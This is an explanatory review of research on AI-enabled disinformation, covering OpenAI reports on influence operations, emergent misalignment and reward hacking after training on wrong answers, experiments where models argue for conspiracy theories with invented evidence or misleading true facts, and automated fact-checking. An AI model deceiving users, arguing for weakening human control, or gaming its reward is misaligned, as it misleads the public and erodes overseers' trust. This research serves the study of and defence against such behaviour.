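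Much of the evidence since then comes from the companies whose models the propagandists use. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the groups it bans. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scammers and hackers (OpenAI, 2025). It has repeatedly found groups adding AI to methods they already had.

One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes close to an experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on the messaging service Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven tweets. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. All the tweets came from a single prompt, so OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI text.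 Six tweets can't settle the question, but it would be hard to explain such a large gap by the quality of the writing.

The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients. These mostly involved distributing material, and included running social media accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and using a network of accounts to amplify the material. Another document proposed a team to interfere in elections, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

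OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6. It put one cluster of accounts with links to China in Category 1, which covers activity on a single platform that doesn't spread further. The main X account of another operation, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

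A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The user's documents described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers. The operation could already produce text, but OpenAI found little evidence that it reached an audience. The most popular video on one YouTube channel had four views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

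Other groups had more success by making their material look credible. A ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote articles that appeared on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that byline and no credible evidence that he exists. It rated the operation at the low end of Category 4, which means a breakout into mainstream media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community".

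The most successful case so far is in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, its first disruption at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report placed almost 100 articles under invented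 names.

These cases suggest that a better argument can sometimes reach a larger audience, because an article has to get past an editor before it reaches a newspaper's readers. A false-reasoning model might be useful for a fake policy paper or a misleading statistical analysis that an expert will read. But for ordinary opinion pieces, the Godsin articles suggest that a standard chatbot and a false PhD are enough to get past an editor.

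AI can also help distribute disinformation. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code that would automatically log in to several social media platforms and manage their interactions there. If reaching an audience is the main obstacle for propagandists, a model that runs hundreds of believable accounts would be more useful to them than one that argues better.

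These reports cover only the people OpenAI catches misusing its products. OpenAI often has to rely on operators' own boasts about their success, and because it sells AI, it has an interest in finding that AI text is not decisive. The reports count views and placements but don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The groups they describe also used general-purpose models, so the reports are good evidence of what limits campaigns now but much weaker evidence of what a specially trained model could do.

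### What does training on falsehood do to the rest of the model?

A model trained to be wrong about one thing may start to misbehave in general. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on incorrect advice about car maintenance. They then told it they needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. Its list started with bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the original model's started with freelance work, selling valuables and consulting.

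Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect earlier in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code, and named it emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers found that training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects could cause it, while training on correct answers did not. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect information. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

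To find out why, the researchers broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers propose that a model trained on bad answers learns to act like the kind of person who would give them, and then behaves like that person on other subjects too.

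For the model trained on insecure code, training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0%. A laboratory could repair a false-reasoning model the same way before using it for anything else, though a propagandist would have no reason to. But the researchers measured misbehaviour on unrelated questions, so the result doesn't show that a repaired model would lose its skill at false arguments.

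Kirchner and colleagues did not test the sneaky prover for emergent misalignment, although it too learned by reinforcement to give wrong answers. There is reason to expect a milder effect, because the same network spent half its training in the helpful role and the sneaky prompt presents the flawed solution as a study aid. Betley and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect of training a model to give bad answers thus seems to depend partly on whether the user had an innocent reason to ask for them.

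Unlike the researchers' prover, a prover rewarded only for convincingness can learn to cheat the judge without being asked to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* summarises a 2025 Anthropic experiment on a similar situation, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The propagandist's training may therefore have worse side effects than the researchers'.

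Training a model on honest persuasion can also make it argue for bad causes. Chang and colleagues, some of them from the safety organisation FAR.AI, removed the 280 deceptive arguments from Anthropic's dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the rest. They tested it on 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes, without telling it to persuade anyone. For each claim, a simulated user expressed doubt, and another AI judged whether the model's reply tried to convince the user that the claim was true.

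The model did so for 23% of the conspiracy claims before training and 59% afterwards. The rate rose from 25% to 33% for claims in favour of weakening human control over AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. In one of these harmful cases, the simulated user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the model "respectfully" disagreed, saying that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

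The training data paired each claim with an argument for it, so the model may have just learned to argue for whatever claim is under discussion. That would be less worrying than a change of character, but the user would get the same reply. The researchers tested one small model and one dataset, relied on an AI judge, and measured whether the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded.

A version of the model trained on openly malicious answers was much more extreme. It argued for 70% of the conspiracy claims and 82% of the plainly harmful ones, while the share of harmless true claims it argued for fell from 91% to 6%. A false-reasoning model this indiscriminate would be a poor propaganda tool, because it would have to tell the truth most of the time to be convincing.

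### Who should have access?

AI researchers first argued about withholding a text generator in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2 that February but at first released only a small version, partly because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The same year, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. They argued for releasing it because it was also the best detector of its own articles, with an accuracy of 92% compared with 73% for the best alternative.

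The argument for releasing Grover doesn't apply to the sneaky prover. Grover's detector was built on its generator, but the verifier in a prover-verifier game is a separate, smaller network that a laboratory can release by itself. The helpful prover is harder to release separately because it shares a network with the sneaky one. A laboratory could instead train a new model on the helpful prover's solutions and release only that model.

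It is fairly easy to argue for keeping the sneaky prover private, since critics can train on its output inside the laboratory and hardly anyone else needs it. Keeping a model private protects less than it did in 2019, however, because open models that will argue for falsehoods are already available. Publishing the method without the model, as OpenAI did in 2024, helps propagandists somewhat, but they can get most of the same benefit from simpler training on persuasive text. Publication also lets other researchers look for weaknesses in the verifier.

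Company rules on persuasion have changed several times. OpenAI used to test how persuasive new models were under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used them after release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called this a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon.

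Usage rules and monitoring work only while the model stays on the company's own servers. They caught the user who was planning the campaign against Takaichi, but had no effect on the models on the operation's own computers. The new framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out. A false-reasoning model is fine-tuned, and the side effects described above are a good reason to test it.

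By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings.

The European Union also changed its approach while drafting its voluntary code of practice, which shows developers of general-purpose AI how to comply with the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft, which made testing for disinformation risks optional. The final version, published that July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models.

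The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Llama model that Dalmiere and colleagues trained to persuade took less than a tenth of that. Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative systems of any size if they are likely to cause significant harm, and Chang and colleagues note that it covers unintended manipulation. But a ban on a small model is hard to enforce when someone can train it privately and run it from another country.

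## How far does false reasoning by AI change what people believe?

In experiments, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory believed it noticeably more after about five minutes with an AI that argued for it. An AI that argued against the theory lowered their belief by about as much. It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the AI's reasoning, because people often believe an AI's claims even when it gives no reasons.

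### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people who gave ratings between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Starting near the middle leaves room to move in both directions and avoids comparing firm believers with firm sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

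The AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every study except the third. Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was almost always arguing for something false.

The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after further training had removed nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

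The averages don't show how many people made large shifts. Among those who heard the case against their theory, 16% shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might be true, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely give it up.

People also rated the AI that misled them more favorably than the one that argued against the theory they had chosen. They found its arguments stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84) and less adversarial, and more of what it told them was new to them. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group. This may be partly because they half believed the theories they had chosen, so the AI was agreeing with them. However, when the paper analyzes all four studies together, the AI that argued against the theory gets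 the better ratings, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. The safer conclusion is that people who had just been misled did not notice anything that made them trust AI less.

Before they left, the misled participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

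That is encouraging, because it suggests such beliefs don't take hold firmly, but few people online will ever get a correction like it. The correction came within minutes, from a second AI that could see the whole conversation, including the first AI's instructions to mislead. Someone who reads a false claim online and sees a fact-check days later, if at all, is in a much worse position.

### The truth constraint

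The second study repeated the first with the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made hardly any difference. The model tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards, and was about as successful.

For the third study, the researchers stopped allowing the model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This is a truth constraint, an instruction or training that limits a model to accurate claims when it persuades. The table shows results for these three studies and for three of the four newer models in the last one. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

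| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

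The truth constraint reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. This comparison is not strictly randomised, because the third study had separate participants, who were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two. But they responded to debunking about as much as the earlier groups did, so it is unlikely that they were simply harder to persuade.

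Under the constraint, the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations. In these, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory as instructed, but its effect was 64% of the standard model's. A rough calculation suggests that each change accounts for about half of the total drop in the model's effect.

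The remaining 64% is mostly the result of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model that may not invent a document can still pick out suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, and arrange true statements to imply a false conclusion. Even in the studies without the constraint, the conversations with the most accurate claims were hardly less persuasive, and belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because some conspiracy theories have more real evidence to draw on than others. But a critic that checks claims one by one would flag little in such a conversation, because the error lies in what the claims suggest together.

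The results for the newer models were similar. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Gemini's or Grok's, but it changed people's beliefs at least as much. All three changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had, perhaps because they wrote much more (about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard GPT-4o).

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually didn't argue for the conspiracy theory when instructed to. It did in only 21.4% of those conversations, while it argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Participants ended up 14 points less convinced of the theory. OpenAI had built something like a truth constraint into a capable model, and it worked without a special prompt. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

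### Does the reasoning add anything to the bare claim?

In these experiments the AI both asserted a falsehood and argued for it. To separate the two effects, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared an AI that only labels a headline true or false with one that also explains why. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their rating. Some of the feedback was honest and some deceptive. GPT-3 generated the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because…"

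The regression in the paper implies these average ratings:

| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A wrong label alone raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.25, so most of the increase came from the label. The explanation was still enough to make people believe false headlines more than true ones, whereas people who got only deceptive labels continued to rate true headlines slightly higher.

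A separate group of 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines, and for them the false explanations had no detectable effect beyond that of the labels. The deceptive labels themselves had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines. People who have no opinion of their own about an obscure fact may simply take the AI's word for it, whether or not it gives an explanation.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most participants leaned toward the correct answer beforehand. Deceptive explanations therefore had more room to change their ratings than honest ones, which mostly confirmed what they already thought.

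The quality of the reasoning mattered somewhat. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less convincing than valid ones. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines or trivia. The finding rests on only one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines, and the valid and invalid explanations may also have differed in other ways. According to the paper's text, the analysis covers only ratings made with an explanation, but the published table lists all 11,780 ratings.

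If the result holds, it is especially bad news about false-reasoning models. People seem somewhat able to notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, but much less able to notice a false premise. The sneaky prover's better solutions contain a single false step, so they lack the type of flaw that readers are most likely to catch.

GPT-3 is a very old model, and its explanations were short. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which have right answers, like the problems used to train false-reasoning models. In the third of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions and then got advice on five of them. On the last of the five, the AI always argued against an answer the student had got right,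 with an average confidence of 95%.

About half the students had a conversation with the AI, while the others saw a single line that named the supposedly correct answer. The conversation led 42% of students to abandon their correct answer, compared with 17% for the single line. The conversation therefore had more than double the effect of the bare assertion, a much larger difference than GPT-3's explanations made. But a conversation contains more than reasoning, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

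*Just the Facts* (2026) isolates the role of evidence better, although only for an AI that argues against conspiracy theories. The version of the AI that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument did far worse than all the others. Evidence, or what looks like evidence, seems to be necessary for a large effect. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people rated it, even on commonsense questions, where they could have relied on their own knowledge.

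### When do people resist?

People who know something about the subject are harder to fool. In all the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the more confident people were in their first answer, the less often the AI changed it. This may also explain the mixed evidence on whether true arguments have an advantage over false ones. When students in the first experiment discussed the questions they were least sure about, the AI persuaded them 82% of the time with a false answer and 76% with a true one, so true answers had no advantage. In the fourth experiment, people discussed questions on which they were about 90% confident. OpenAI's GPT-5 persuaded them 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance.

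In the same experiment, arguing for a falsehood reduced human persuaders' success much more than the AI's. The humans succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth, 33% when they argued for a falsehood, and 26% when the falsehood was an answer they had themselves rejected. An AI apparently loses less of its persuasiveness when it defends something it "knows" to be wrong.

Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as better informed about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive AI explanation. Scores on a test of people's tendency to stop and reflect, which usually predict how well they spot false news, did not predict resistance to the deceptive AI.

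People also learn to distrust a bad adviser if someone tells them the right answers. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students found out after each conversation whether the AI had been right. If it had been wrong four times, 21% of them accepted its false answer to the last question, compared with 67% if it had been right four times. Among students who got no feedback, 48% accepted the false answer from the AI that had always been wrong and 38% from the one that had always been right, a difference that could be chance. Readers of political or medical claims seldom get such quick feedback. Even when they do, a deceiver could win their trust by being accurate at first, before making the false claims that matter.

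Style affects how well people notice bad logic. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), AI models rewrote fallacious arguments to make them more emotional. People were about 14.5% worse, in relative terms, at identifying the fallacies in the new versions, although they found them only very slightly more convincing. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares nine AI debaters with human ones. The AIs took the top nine places when judged on overall appeal, but humans were much more competitive on logic.

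It also matters who people think the author is. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated sound comments as more logical than fallacious ones by 1.47 points when they had no information about the author, 1.28 when they believed an AI had written them, and only 0.42 when they believed a human had. People would therefore find it harder to tell a fallacious argument from a sound one if an AI posted it under an invented human name.

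### Training a model to persuade

None of the models in these experiments had special training in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what such training adds. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

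Their most successful method resembles the variant of the prover-verifier game that rewards convincingness alone, except that the judge learned from real people. The judge was a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open models, this method increased the change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This is a mild form of the drift that Kirchner and colleagues saw in their prover, since the researchers had not asked for falsehoods.

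Having the model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations improved its accuracy by 4.9 points but did not measurably increase its persuasiveness.

Other changes that made models more persuasive came with larger drops in accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The most persuasive prompt told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get almost 30% of its claims wrong.

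The false claims may be a by-product rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That test is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their experiments, the number of false claims also made no difference to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

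*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the quantity of claims is what persuades people. The AIs in the study were more persuasive than champion debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to a human's speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. People hardly noticed which claims were wrong, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

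Permission to fabricate added nothing on political issues, while a ban on fabrication greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories. These results seem to conflict, but the supply of facts on each topic helps to reconcile them. On a question such as immigration policy, both sides have plenty of facts to cite, so a persuader has little need to invent any. Fewer facts support a false theory, so fabrication should help most in defending plainly false claims.

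### How long does the effect last?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their 2025 experiment and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The follow-up to the 2026 experiments covered 2,782 people, five to ten months after the conversations. The AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

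One conversation thus still has a small effect after most of a year. An effect of that size would matter in a close vote if many people had such a conversation shortly before it. People normally use chatbots repeatedly, but no one has yet tested whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or make it last longer.

All these follow-ups concern political opinions. Before participants left the experiment, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had tried to mislead, as ethics required, so their results can't show how long a false belief would have lasted uncorrected. The belief might fade like a political opinion, or it might last longer if the person looked for more on the subject and found the websites that promote it.

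### From belief to behaviour

Conspiracy theories do the most harm to others when believers act on them or spread them. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory, and say how likely they were to share it, both before and after an AI argued against the theory. Afterwards, the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22.2 points.

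Arguing for the theory had far less effect than debunking it. The share of people willing to publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 percentage points after a conversation with Claude and 8.5 points after one with Grok, but both increases could be due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory, the share fell by 20.8 points. Even in conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed people's posts about three times as much as promotion did.

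The gap is surprising because the two kinds of argument had moved private belief by similar amounts. It also appeared among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. A person who has become 70% confident in a theory may still prefer not to endorse it publicly. If so, false reasoning by AI would spread less between people than its effect on belief suggests. However, nobody in the experiment published anything, and people who post anonymously have less of a reputation to lose.

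Persuasion can change what people do with real money. In one of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had discussed something unrelated, while professional fundraisers increased donations by less than 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI group nor the fundraiser group gave detectably more than people who had heard no appeal. The experiment also involved only a small sum and a good cause.

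### Paid participants and willing listeners

The people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. Hardly anyone gives a stranger on social media that much time. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same model. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were unsure about the theory they discussed, so the results don't show whether an AI could persuade a confident sceptic or how much it would strengthen a believer's conviction.

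Almost all the results are self-reported, so some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Two findings count against this as the main explanation. The effect lasted for months, which politeness towards the researchers probably would not, and politeness should have affected the social media posts as much as the belief ratings. The effect also does not seem to depend on people being unaware that the AI is trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew this in advance still lowered their belief in the conspiracy theory by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than the fall among people who had no warning.

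Laboratory experiments may also understate the effect in some ways. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had read in the consent form that the information might be inaccurate, and those in the experiments by Jones and colleagues knew that their adviser might sometimes be wrong. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to ask a chatbot, want an answer, and may have come to trust the chatbot over months of use. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Age and politics made no reliable difference.

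## How would a general critic check online claims, and at what cost?

Models that can argue for false claims can also look for them. If this is cheap enough, every widely read claim can be checked, and people gain less by lying. The most ambitious version of this argument is in *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought compares honesty with corruption. Where most people lie, a lie is unremarkable and has few consequences for the liar, so lying continues. Where most people are honest, a suspicious statement is worth investigating, so lying is usually not worth the risk. Cheap checking could help a society become more honest in this way, and most of the benefit would then come from people deciding not to lie rather than from a critic catching them.

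The argument works best for people with a reputation to protect, and Forethought mostly limits its honest society to people who aren't anonymous. A politician or newspaper's reputation suffers when a critic exposes a false claim, but someone running a thousand fake accounts can just open another. A general critic could still warn those accounts' readers if its check is correct.

### One post, step by step

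Suppose someone posts: "In March the council put new air filters in our schools. Asthma admissions at the county hospital have gone up 30% since then. The council is choking our children." Suppose the first two sentences are true but the filters are harmless. Admissions rose because a neighbouring hospital closed its children's ward in April and the county hospital took the ward's patients.

The critic first splits the post into claims that it can check separately. It needs to know which town "our schools" refers to, which it may have to find in the author's profile, and which hospital and date the 30% refers to. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites research showing that aggressive splitting can remove this kind of context. But splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that treated statements with several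 parts as single claims and accepted them when the evidence supported only some of the parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) points out that a mistake at this stage can also make the final verdict wrong.

Next the critic chooses which claims are worth checking. *ContextClaim* (2026) analyses errors that models make at this step. Of the statements that the models wrongly judged checkable, 27% were opinions or calls to action that mentioned real people or organisations. Of the checkable claims that they missed, 14% were hidden in a metaphor. A model could easily miss "The council is choking our children" for this reason. A critic that dismissed it as abuse would skip the only false claim in the post.

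Then the critic has to find evidence, and the ward closure may appear only in a local newspaper. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had a small open model check the same 293 claims twice, once by searching small collections of passages chosen for relevance, and once by searching some 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from real life, the full archive of web pages gathered for each claim. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the larger collections, and letting the model ask follow-up questions and search again didn't recover the loss. On the open web, someone may also have planted false pages for the critic to find.

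A critic can have the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Under the easy condition, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, though it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic safeguard detected that no passage supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

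True evidence about something slightly different can also mislead. For example, the critic might find a report that some air cleaners give off ozone, which irritates the lungs, but the school filters work differently. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without help. When the researchers added a true text that didn't apply to the question, the models chose the wrong answer it suggested 29% of the time on average. One model did so 73% of the time, and the other five between 16% and 26%.

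The critic now writes a short critique with a link to its source. For example, it might write, "The county hospital took over a neighbouring hospital's child patients in April. Across both hospitals, asthma admissions have not risen." The critique could still cite a page that doesn't quite support it, or include a jab at the author. The social network X has filters for such problems in its Community Notes programme, where volunteers and, since September 2025, AI systems propose notes on misleading posts. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the AI writer run by their employer, SpaceXAI, which also runs Community Notes. One filter predicts whether readers will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Another compares screenshots of the post and the source, so that a note calling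 a photo old has to link to the same photo.

The last step is to decide whether to show the critique. X shows a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. In a newer version, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), an AI drafts the note and can revise it for up to two weeks as raters suggest changes. A correct note may fail because too few people rate it, or because it arrives after most readers have left. The table shows how SpaceXAI's system handled posts from the largest feed that X offers to AI writers, over four weeks in June 2026. A post enters this feed when at least one user does something that suggests doubt, such as asking X's chatbot whether the post is true.

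| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Selected as worth an attempt | 116,649 |
| AI drafted a note | 76,787 |
| AI submitted a note to raters | 8,981 |
| X showed the note to everyone | 946 |

Only about one post in 720 got a note from this feed. Many of the others presumably didn't need one, and some had notes from other writers, so the figure measures how selective the system is, not how many falsehoods it missed.

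### When every fact is true

A critic that looked up the first two sentences of the asthma post would find both true. The error is in the inference from "since then" to "because of". The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in *Proposal on AI evaluation*, by contrast, reaches a true conclusion through broken reasoning. A general critic therefore has to check facts and inferences separately.

Bad inferences from true facts can do more damage than false facts. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports an estimate that vaccine-sceptical Facebook links flagged as false by fact-checkers reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, many of them to mainstream news outlets, reduced it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. One typical unflagged story reported that a healthy young person had died after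 getting the vaccine. Flagged links were more persuasive to people who saw them, but far more people saw the unflagged ones. A critic that only checked facts would have missed most of the harm.

*Missci* (2024) shows one way to check an inference. It treats a false claim as the conclusion of an argument and writes out the unstated premise that the argument needs. For the asthma post, that premise is that nothing else after March would have raised admissions. The critic can then look for evidence against the premise, for instance by checking admissions in towns that didn't get the filters. This is harder than looking up a stated fact, because the critic has to think of explanations that the post never mentions. Even if the critic succeeds, it may show only that the conclusion is unsupported, which doesn't justify labeling the post "false".

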